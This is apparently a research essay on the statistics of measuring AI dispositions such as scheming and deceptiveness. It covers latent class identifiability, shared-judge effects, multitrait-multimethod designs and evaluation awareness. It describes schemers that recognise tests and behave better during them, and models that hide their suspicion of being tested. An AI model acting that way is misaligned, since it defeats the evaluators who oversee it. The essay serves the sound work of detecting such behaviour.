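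These three numbers aren't enough to find π and three gaps. The missing equation comes from how often all three results are positive. This determines the average product of the three indicators' deviations from their means, which is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃, or 0.02304 here. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the gaps:

V = 0.02304 / √(0.0768 × 0.064 × 0.048) = 1.5

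V depends only on π, the share of schemers. Rearranging gives π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²) = 0.16, so π = 0.5 ± √(0.25 − 0.16), which is either 0.2 or 0.8.

The calculation that gives factor loadings also gives the gaps. For the monitor evaluation, 0.0768 × 0.064 / 0.048 = 0.1024. Dividing by 0.16 gives a squared gap of 0.64, so the gap is 0.8. Across all models, 26 per cent test positive on this evaluation. If 20 per cent scheme, the positive rate is 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.9 among schemers and 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1 among the rest.

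The other solution, in which 80 per cent scheme, describes the same two groups with their names exchanged, which statisticians call label swapping. Evaluators can choose between the solutions by assuming that schemers test positive more often than non-schemers. That assumption is usually sensible for a medical test, but it could be wrong for scheming, because a schemer that recognises a test might behave better than an honest model that makes occasional mistakes.

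### More than two types

Evaluators might want to distinguish between models that never scheme, models that scheme only when told to, and models that scheme unprompted. The number of indicators this requires follows from a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) applied it to latent class models in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*.

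For each of three indicators, Kruskal's theorem uses a table with one row per type, giving the probability of each result. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r types, the solution is unique apart from label swapping if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

A yes-or-no indicator has two possible results, so its rank can't exceed 2, and the ranks of three such indicators add up to at most 6. Two types require a total of 6, but three types require 8.

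Allman and colleagues get round this limit by combining indicators. A pair of yes-or-no indicators has four possible results, so with three types it can have a rank of 3. Five indicators, grouped as two pairs and a single, can then have ranks that add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 indicators are enough for r types, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Types | Minimum under the counting rule | Enough according to Allman and colleagues | Number actually needed |
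|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The row for three types shows that having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that a model is identified. Four indicators give 15 equations for 14 unknowns, but Leo Goodman found in 1974 that this model isn't identified. The frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns fit them equally well.

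For five types, the bound is higher than necessary. Bocci and Chiantini (2011) proved in *On the identifiability of binary Segre products* that six indicators are enough. They also showed that with five indicators the equations have exactly two solutions, not counting those that only swap the types' labels.

These results establish generic identifiability, which allows for exceptions at special values of the unknowns. For example, if two types have the same positive rate on every indicator, nobody can tell how many models belong to each. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) calls the difference between generic and strict identifiability negligible for practical data analysis. That is reasonable when the true values are far from an exception, but a rare type puts them close to one. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of types is known,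 but it rarely would be for AI models.

### When two indicators are enough

A second group of AI models can take the place of a third indicator. The design comes from Hui and Walter (1980), *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, who wanted to measure the accuracy of a new medical test without a perfect test to compare it with. They gave two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three equations, making six in total. The six unknowns are two positive rates for each test and the rate of disease in each population.

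Suppose that evaluators have only the monitor and copying evaluations, but can give them to two groups of models. In the first group 20 per cent scheme, and in the second 60 per cent do. Between the first group and the second, the positive rate rises from 26 to 58 per cent on the monitor evaluation and from 32 to 56 per cent on the copying evaluation. These increases are 32 and 24 points, so the gaps between schemers and non-schemers on the two evaluations must be in the ratio 4 to 3. Combined with the covariances within the groups, 0.0768 and 0.1152, the rates leave only two solutions, the correct one and its mirror image, in which the labels are swapped.

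The design has three assumptions:

- The disposition is more common in one group than in the other. If the shares were equal, the second group would only repeat the first group's three equations, and there would be five unknowns.
- Each indicator has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.
- The indicators are independent within each type.

The second assumption would be doubtful if the groups were older and newer AI models. Newer schemers might be better at hiding, which would lower the sensitivity of every evaluation. With six equations and six unknowns, evaluators couldn't detect this. A third group with a different share of schemers would add three equations and one unknown, leaving two equations as a check.

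Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first population and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. Among 362 patients from the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent.

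The agreement is encouraging, but the check isn't fully independent, because it comes from the same study as the second population. Hui and Walter suggest that it is reasonable to assume two tests are independent when they have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own two tests both look for a skin reaction on the arm.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses the design to estimate the error rates of machine-learning classifiers on unlabelled data. If there is only one population, the method first splits it in two using latent class analysis or a similar technique.

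Two indicators can also be enough when evaluators study several yes-or-no dispositions at once, as long as each indicator measures only one of them. Gu (2022) proved in *Blessing of Dependence* that if each disposition has exactly two indicators, the model is identified only when the dispositions are related. The two-indicator rule for factors has the same condition. Evaluators can test this condition by checking whether the indicators of one disposition are related to those of another.

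### When few models have the disposition

The covariance between two indicators contains the term π(1 − π), which is largest when half the models scheme and shrinks towards zero as schemers become rare. The table shows this for two evaluations that each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and so a gap of 0.6.

| Share of models that scheme | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.36 |
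| 20% | 0.058 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.032 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last correlation is exactly zero, and it would also be zero if every model schemed. In either case, evaluators would have only the rate of positive results on each evaluation. If 80 per cent of models tested positive on one, the models could all be schemers and the test could have a sensitivity of 0.8, or they could all be honest and the test could have a false-positive rate of 0.8. More indicators wouldn't help, because their results would be uncorrelated too. Evaluators would need to include some models that differ in the disposition, such as models trained to have it.

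At 2 per cent the latent class model is identified in principle, but the correlation of 0.04 is less than half the typical chance error with 134 AI models. Reducing that error to half the size of the correlation would take about 2,200 models.

False positives cause most of the problem. When 2 per cent of models scheme, non-schemers produce 92 per cent of the positive results on each evaluation. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent instead of 20, the correlation between evaluations would be 0.49. Evaluators looking for a rare type should therefore prioritise specificity. Even then, a sample of 134 models would contain only about three schemers, too few to estimate sensitivity well.

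The problem also arises when the disposition is treated as a degree. Worku (2018), in *Distance models for analysis of multivariate binary data*, simulated factor analyses of yes-or-no indicators that were positive only 5 to 15 per cent of the time. With three indicators for each of two factors and a sample of 100, the software failed to reach a solution in 54 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the loadings and the correlation between the factors. With a sample of 3,000, it failed in at most 15 per cent.

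### When the indicators are related within a type

All these methods assume that the indicators are independent within each type. Medical tests often break this assumption. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives two common reasons: severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and some tests work by the same mechanism.

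AI models may also differ in severity, with some schemers scheming more readily than others. The same problem arises if the disposition is really a degree and the analyst splits it into two types. If deceptiveness follows a normal distribution and evaluators split the models at its average, scores on the earlier trading and coding evaluations, which correlate at 0.56 across all models, still correlate at about 0.32 within each half.

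Repeating a single evaluation is risky for a related reason. The runs share the peculiarities of its scenarios, as with the trading evaluation earlier, so they aren't independent within a type. This is a problem even though, according to *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, three observations per individual with the same test can be enough to estimate its accuracy.

Pepe and Janes show how large the errors can be, using three hearing tests taken by 666 people whose true condition was known. The latent class model estimated that 54 per cent had impaired hearing, when 42 per cent did, and it overstated the tests' accuracy. Its results suggested classifying people as impaired if at least two tests were positive, but this rule wrongly labelled 42 per cent of those with normal hearing as impaired and missed 30 per cent of those with impaired hearing. With only three tests, no one could have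 detected the problem from the results alone.

With four tests, researchers can detect dependence between tests but can't reliably find its source. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests for a disease. Only the first two tests were related, and only among people with the disease. When they fitted about half a million data sets with a model that assumed independence, the model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests by 0.09, and sometimes by as much as 0.4.

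The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74 per cent of data sets. The rate fell from 82 per cent at a disease prevalence of 50 per cent to 66 per cent at a prevalence of 20 per cent. The check flagged the pair of tests that was actually related only 12 per cent of the time, but flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 65 per cent of the time.

This happens because the fitting procedure tends to match the pair of tests that agree most, usually the related pair, by distorting the tests' estimated accuracy. The mismatch then appears elsewhere. The check worked well mainly when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the related ones. An evaluator who removed the tests it flagged would often discard the good ones.

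Analysts can instead allow for dependence between tests in the model. Keddie and colleagues recommend this even when analysts are unsure that dependence exists, because the more general model was only slightly less precise in their simulations. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when they correctly specified which pairs of tests were related. When they left the pairs unspecified, the method did reasonably well if there was only one type of dependence, but often failed to reach an answer when the pattern was complex.

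## What makes indicators independent

The rules so far assume that indicators are unrelated once the disposition is held fixed. A shared judge, scenario writer or prompt can break this assumption even when a one-factor model fits perfectly. Inferring a single disposition therefore takes at least three indicators with unrelated errors, however large the battery is. In practice, evaluators usually have to score the disposition in three different ways, because errors from a shared scoring method recur in every new run and scenario.

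### What local independence means

Under local independence, the trading and coding evaluations, which correlate at 0.56 across all AI models, should be uncorrelated among equally deceptive ones. If a shared judge raises the overall correlation to 0.71, the correlation among equally deceptive models becomes

(0.71 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.35

where 0.36 and 0.51 are the unique variances of the two evaluations.

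Scores can be locally independent and still correlate. Indicators of the same disposition should correlate, and if they don't, at least one is probably a poor measure. Scores can also be uncorrelated because local independence fails. Suppose a judge must label each misleading answer as either a false statement or an omission. Answers that go into one category can't go into the other, so the unique parts of the two scores are negatively related. If both scores have loadings of 0.5, the disposition produces a correlation of 0.25, and a covariance of −0.25 between the unique parts would cancel it.

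Building tests separately doesn't guarantee local independence. Two teams that never meet may use the same AI judge, or may both write scenarios that read like fiction. One team can also build several evaluations that are locally independent. A shared feature breaks local independence only if it affects some AI models' scores more than others'. If a judge gives every model half a point too much, the correlations between tests don't change, because they depend only on differences between models. But if the judge gives extra credit for polished prose, it raises some models' scores on everything it grades, which adds to the correlations.

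Local independence also depends on which factors the analyst includes. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* describes a model in which each score depends on a trait, a method and a residual, and only the residuals must be uncorrelated. Adding a factor for the shared judge can therefore restore local independence. But evaluators also need scores from other judges to estimate that factor.

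### How a shared judge can pass for a disposition

Suppose that several evaluations have loadings of only 0.4 on deceptiveness, so that any two of them correlate at 0.16. One judge grades them all, and AI models differ in how well their style suits that judge. If this adds 0.38 to every correlation, the evaluators observe 0.54. Each score follows the equation

x = 0.4F + 0.62M + e

where F is deceptiveness and M is a method factor, meaning a shared cause that comes from how evaluators obtained the scores. The two factors are unrelated, and 0.62 is the square root of 0.38.

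A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of √0.54, or about 0.73. The tetrad test described earlier can't detect the problem, because every product it compares is 0.54 × 0.54. The evaluators would conclude that deceptiveness accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in each evaluation, when it actually accounts for 16 per cent.

Deceptiveness makes up 0.16 / 0.54, or about 30 per cent, of the factor's variance, and the judge's preferences make up the rest. More evaluations with the same judge would measure this mixture more precisely, but its correlation with deceptiveness would still be only 0.54.

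Scoring format seems to strongly affect how AI benchmarks correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it tests whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Format is the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When formats are divided only into AI judges and all others, the coefficient for format rises to 0.526 and the one for concept falls to −0.058.

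Tests of social bias show a similar pattern. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. These benchmarks weren't designed for such comparisons, so differences in concept partly overlap with differences in format, and benchmarks with AI judges may share other features. Even so, the results are good reason to doubt a factor based on scores from one judge.

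### How many indicators need unrelated errors

Not every pair of indicators has to be locally independent. Under Kenny's rules, a disposition can be identified from three indicators whose errors are unrelated to one another, or from two if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of an indicator of a related disposition. Further indicators may share errors with these, as long as each has errors unrelated to those of at least one other indicator in the battery. For any two dispositions, at least one indicator of the first must also have errors unrelated to those of an indicator of the second.

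Suppose evaluators have twelve evaluations of deceptiveness, and each of three judges grades four of them. Evaluations graded by the same judge have related errors, but taking one from each judge gives three indicators with unrelated errors. If a single judge grades all twelve, no two have unrelated errors, and the twelve identify the factor no better than one indicator would. If there are two judges, the evaluators can get only two indicators with unrelated errors, so they also need to measure a disposition related to deceptiveness and score it in a third way.

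The judges' errors also have to be unrelated. AI judges from different companies may still share blind spots, especially for subtle failures that most current models overlook.

### Crossing dispositions with methods

Psychologists have a standard design for separating the effect of a disposition from the effect of the method used to measure it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and a particular method of measuring it. In the paper's multitrait-multimethod design, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

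In an invented example, evaluators measure both deceptiveness and power-seeking with three methods: an AI judge, human graders, and a program that checks a model's actions against system logs. Every score has a loading of 0.6 on its disposition, and the dispositions correlate at 0.3. Errors in scores from the same method have a covariance of 0.3.

| Scores compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
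| Same disposition, different methods | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Different dispositions, different methods | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Different dispositions, same method | 0.108 + 0.3 | 0.41 |

Evaluators who used only the AI judge would see a correlation of 0.408 and couldn't tell how much of it came from the judge. With all three methods, they can divide 0.108 by 0.36 to recover the true correlation of 0.3 between the dispositions, and subtract 0.108 from 0.408 to get the effect of sharing a method.

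Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for accepting such measures:

- Scores for the same trait from different methods have a correlation clearly above zero.
- That correlation is higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits have the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods are involved.

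The invented example fails the third condition because 0.36 is lower than 0.41. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was probably typical of research on individual differences.

One example concerns honesty in schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy and at 0.78 with their ratings of drive at school, but at only 0.12 with honesty as measured by a word-association test. The test's reliability was just 0.38, but that doesn't explain the low correlation, which could have been as high as 0.55 given the reliabilities of both measures.

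Another example resembles the search for a general tendency behind many safety scores. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which might suggest a general attitude to authority. When the same people filled in a checklist, the correlation was only 0.23. Their interview and checklist results for attitude towards their boss correlated at −0.10.

*Applied Psychometrics* notes that the simplest possible grid has two dispositions and two methods. This grid is too small for identification because its four scores give only ten equations for eleven unknowns: four loadings, four unique variances, the correlation between the dispositions, and one error covariance for each method. The table counts equations and unknowns in the same way for larger grids, with one score for each combination of disposition and method.

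| Dispositions | Methods | Equations | Unknowns | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 21 | 21 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 45 | 30 | Yes |

With only two methods, evaluators can't determine the loadings, however many dispositions they measure. They could multiply every loading for one method by 1.1 and divide every loading for the other by 1.1, and the correlations between methods would stay the same. Correlations within a method don't determine the loadings either, because each has its own unknown error covariance. With three methods, each disposition has three indicators with unrelated errors, as Kenny's rule requires. Two methods are enough only with an extra assumption, such as equal loadings for the two scores of each disposition.

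These counts treat method effects as correlations between errors. The alternative is to give each method its own factor. Marsh, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, uses a version of this with at least three traits and three methods. Its "method" factors sometimes contained trait variance, so removing them could also remove some of the variance due to the disposition. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried both approaches on 255 sets of correlations from real data. The version with correlated errors gave a proper solution for 99 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for the version with method factors.

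*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about which statistical model is best. It recommends using several indicators for each combination of trait and method, so that researchers can remove chance error before comparing correlations. With three indicators per combination, even two traits and three methods would take 18 evaluations.

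### Repeated runs are not new indicators

Evaluators often run the same scenario many times. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, separates variation that repetition removes from variation it doesn't.

Suppose that differences between AI models in their general tendency to lie have a variance of 0.10. Models also react differently to particular scenarios, which adds 0.30, and chance differences between runs add 0.60. With s scenarios and n runs of each, the reliability of a model's average score is

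0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30/s + 0.60/(sn))

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

One run in each of 20 scenarios is far more informative than 1,000 runs of one scenario. A model's reaction to a scenario is the same in every run, so repeating a single scenario can't raise its reliability above 0.25. Repeated ratings by an AI judge have the same problem, because the effects of the particular prompt and judge model stay constant across them (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). *CyclicJudge* (2026), which separates the sources of variation in judged benchmarks, recommends using as many distinct scenarios as possible.

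Agreement between runs overstates reliability, as with the two runs of the trading evaluation earlier. Two batches of 1,000 runs of one scenario would correlate above 0.99. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI judge graded 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A bad judge that repeated its scores would have received the same coefficient.

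Adding scenarios does not remove the effect of a shared judge. If the judge's bias toward certain models adds 0.05 to the variance of the models' scores, the reliability of 20 scenarios with 50 runs each falls from 0.87 to 0.60. More scenarios cannot raise it above 0.67 unless evaluators also add judges.

### A strong general factor and a weak one

Two studies looked for a common factor behind many alignment evaluations and got very different results. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 AI models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and power-seeking. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from 1 to 5. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed 33 evaluations as background to a training experiment. These evaluations came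 from both OpenAI and outside researchers, and they differed in format and subject.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations |
| AI models | 24 from nine providers | 13 from OpenAI |
| Origin of the indicators | One project, one main judge | Many projects |
| Mean correlation | 0.540 | 0.107 |
| Variance on first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |

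The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Some of the variance it captures is due to chance. When Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled the scores to remove any real relation, the first component usually captured 15 to 21 per cent of the variance, and the mean correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03. OpenAI's evaluations therefore have something in common, but not much.

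Capability may be part of what the indicators share in both studies. Petrova and Burden found that their general factor correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across the 19 models with both measures. Removing capability from OpenAI's scores reduced the mean correlation to 0.063.

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha is a common measure of how consistently a set of indicators ranks those who take the test. Here it adds little, because it follows almost entirely from the number of behaviours and their mean correlation:

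37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98

With a mean correlation of only 0.107, 37 indicators would still have an alpha of 0.82.

One explanation for the difference is that Petrova and Burden's scores share a method. The same judge graded all 37 behaviours on the same scale, and the top grade required a response to be "appropriate and helpful" whatever the behaviour, so a model that generally writes good answers might score higher on every behaviour. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. In the invented battery above, loadings of 0.4 and a shared judge produced a correlation of 0.54.

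Scores from human graders and the AI judge correlated at 0.84, but the two rarely agreed on which failures had occurred (agreement was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is consistent with a halo effect, in which both might have graded partly on a general impression. Petrova and Burden suggest other causes, including ambiguous criteria and the design of the grading interface.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also regraded about 450 conversations. Their scores correlated at 0.77 and 0.72 with Claude's, and Claude showed almost no bias towards Claude models. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether the behaviours would still correlate at 0.54 if different judges had graded them. The regraded conversations were only about 2 per cent of the total, fewer than one for each combination of model and behaviour.

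A halo effect can't have influenced every behaviour's score equally, though. The same judge graded strategic deception and self-preservation, but strategic deception had a loading of 0.96 on the first component, while self-preservation had a loading of −0.11.

The other explanation is that OpenAI's models are too similar. Indicators of a disposition correlate more weakly when the models differ less in it. For this alone to reduce a correlation of 0.54 to 0.107, the variance of the common factor would have to fall to about a tenth, and its standard deviation to about a third. Petrova and Burden's overall scores suggest a smaller reduction, with a standard deviation of 0.47 for all 24 models and 0.34 for the four from OpenAI. But OpenAI's analysis doesn't include two of those four, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B. The other two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, are only 0.25 points apart, so a large reduction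 remains possible.

The benchmark study by Desai and colleagues suggests that the range of models is at most part of the explanation. Their 53 models came from 31 families and varied enormously in size, yet benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often had correlations near zero or negative. Those benchmarks, like OpenAI's evaluations, used various methods, so a shared method seems likely to account for a good part of Petrova and Burden's 0.54. The evidence is indirect, because the benchmarks used single-turn tasks and covered different concepts from Petrova and Burden's longer conversations.

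Researchers could settle the question by giving OpenAI's evaluations to Petrova and Burden's 24 models. If the narrow range of models kept the mean correlation low, it should rise towards 0.54. If it stayed near 0.1, the range would not be the explanation. A cheaper test would be to regrade Petrova and Burden's conversations with a different judge for each group of behaviours. If sharing a judge raised the correlations, behaviours with different judges should correlate much less than those with the same judge. This test wouldn't remove any effect of the shared scenario-writing process.

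For such a test, evaluators should assign judges to behaviours rather than to AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes the common precaution of not letting judges rate models from their own provider. This prevents favouritism but can create a new shared cause, because some judges are stricter than others. In Petrova and Burden's comparison, Gemini's grades averaged 4.15, Claude's 4.06 and GPT-5.2's 3.43. If each model received the average grade of the two judges from other providers, OpenAI's models would avoid the strictest judge and gain more than 0.3 points on every behaviour relative to Anthropic's and Google's models. Evaluators can correct for this if all the judges grade some of the same conversations.

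### Evaluation awareness as a shared cause

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can affect every evaluation in a battery, even if different people wrote and graded each one.

If AI models differ in how readily they recognise tests, and behave better when they do, test awareness adds to the correlations between indicators. If awareness had a loading of 0.5 on every indicator and were unrelated to the disposition, it would add 0.25 to each correlation. Awareness can also hide a disposition. If the most deceptive models were the best at recognising tests, their good behaviour during tests would reduce the differences evaluators were looking for.

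If awareness of being tested changes every model's score by the same amount, correlations can't reveal it. For example, four models might lie in 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of test scenarios, but in 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of similar situations in real use. Their deviations from the mean are the same, so every correlation is the same too. Correlations would also stay the same if every model lied exactly twice as often outside tests.

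Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 of them to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, and their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer releases did better than older ones in every family of closed models, so test awareness could make generations behave differently in ways that look like differences in disposition.

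Models mention their suspicions less often, and the rate varies a lot between models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of models that control robots, suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of longer ones where reasoning was visible. Most of the episodes in which suspicion appeared came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

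DeepSeek's model behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, but it carried out the dangerous instruction.

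Even if suspicion lowered the unsafe rate by 15 percentage points, a model that suspected a test in 9 per cent of episodes would have an overall unsafe rate only about 1.4 points lower. Suspicion that infrequent would rarely affect the correlations much. But models may recognise many tests without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the outputs of six open models with their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet an AI judge found signs of evaluation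 awareness in at most 6.1 per cent of any model's outputs.

Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. The two measures therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's first condition. The probe may detect something else about benchmark prompts, such as their style, or the models may recognise a test without writing that down. The measures are somewhat connected, since pushing the activations in the probe's "evaluation" direction made models mention tests more often. Until researchers know why the scores disagree, a low rate of stated suspicion is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

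To detect a change that affects all models equally, evaluators have to compare tests with real use. Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, partly to check that the benefits of their training weren't limited to artificial prompts. Adding evaluations like these to a battery would help show whether scores on artificial tests are too favourable.

### Internal readouts as a different method

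A probe could also be a separate way to measure a disposition, alongside judges and programs that check a model's actions. It doesn't depend on how a grader reads the answer. But researchers have to train it on labelled examples, and the labels determine what it measures.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave a score of 0.998, and a probe for unsafe responses correctly gave 0.069. Evaluators who used the harmful-request probe to measure unsafe behaviour would have counted the refusal as an almost certain failure.

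The probe for unsafe responses works from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama and between 0.89 and 0.94 for three other models. Li and colleagues trained it on labels from AI judges, so if those judges mistake a certain style for safety, the probe can learn the same mistake. Its errors would then be related to the judges' errors, and it would not count as a new method in a multitrait-multimethod grid.

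Labels from another source, such as system logs of what the model did, would avoid this problem, but the probe might still rely on a misleading clue. Li and colleagues found that in one set of scenarios, the length of Llama's response alone predicted the target with an AUROC of 0.995. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so a probe that responds to length could make the same error as they do, even if no judge supplied its labels.

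Evaluators would also need to make probe scores comparable between AI models, because each model needs its own probe and activations in different models have no common unit. They could set each probe's threshold using the same kind of logged behaviour, then count how often each model's score crosses its threshold on a common set of prompts.

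## How many indicators must be pure

A battery that covers several dispositions needs at least one pure indicator of each, unless evaluators know in some other way which dispositions each indicator does not reflect. The other indicators can each reflect several dispositions. With m dispositions, a total of 2m + 1 indicators is usually enough. Showing that an indicator is pure takes more indicators, because correlations reveal an impurity only when another indicator shares it.

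### Purity and reliability

A pure indicator depends on one factor and on nothing else that the other indicators share. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) adds that pure indicators must not influence one another.

A pure indicator can be very unreliable. An evaluation is pure if deceptiveness accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in its scores and chance accounts for the rest. An indicator can also be reliable but impure, as when deceptiveness and capability each account for 45 per cent of the variance in its scores and other evaluations also depend on capability. More runs would reduce the noise in the first evaluation but wouldn't remove the effect of capability from the second.

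Whether an indicator is pure depends on the rest of the battery. The trading evaluation probably requires some financial knowledge. If no other evaluation does, this knowledge belongs to trading's unique part and does no harm. If the evaluators add an accounting evaluation, the two share financial knowledge as a second cause, and neither is pure any more.

### Rotation

Suppose the evaluators measure deceptiveness with the trading and coding evaluations and power-seeking with the permissions and computing evaluations, and the two dispositions are correlated at 0.5 as before. They add an audit evaluation, in which an auditor asks a model about extra access it has given itself. This evaluation reflects both dispositions.

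The table gives two sets of loadings. The "misconduct" factor is high in models that both lie and seek power, and the "contrast" factor is high in models that lie more than they seek power. The two factors are uncorrelated.

| Evaluation | Deceptiveness | Power-seeking | Misconduct | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 0.80 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Permissions | 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.30 |
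| Computing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| Audit | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Both sets produce the same correlations. Trading and permissions, for instance, correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the first and at 0.69 × 0.52 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.24 under the second. The first set describes two related dispositions, while the second describes a general tendency to misbehave plus a difference in style. Both fit the data equally well, as would infinitely many other pairs of factors. Statisticians call moving between such pairs rotation, because on a graph it turns the axes while the points stay where they are.

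Each new factor is a weighted sum of the old ones, so replacing m factors involves m sums with m weights each, or m² free numbers. Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, give m² as the minimum number of restrictions needed to choose one solution. With two factors, setting both variances to 1 and two loadings to zero provides the four restrictions needed.

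A pure indicator of each disposition supplies those zeros. If trading is a pure indicator of deceptiveness, deceptiveness must combine misconduct and contrast in the same proportions as trading does, 0.69 to 0.40. Dividing both weights by √(0.69² + 0.40²) = 0.80 gives deceptiveness a variance of 1, with weights of 0.87 and 0.50. If permissions is a pure indicator of power-seeking, the same steps give power-seeking weights of 0.87 and −0.50. The correlation between the two dispositions is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as it should be. The loadings that follow for the other indicators show that coding and computing are also pure and that audit loads on both dispositions, at 0.4 and 0.3.

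Evaluators have to rely on their knowledge of how the evaluations work to establish that trading and permissions are pure indicators. If trading also reflected power-seeking, the factor that evaluators called deceptiveness would include some power-seeking.

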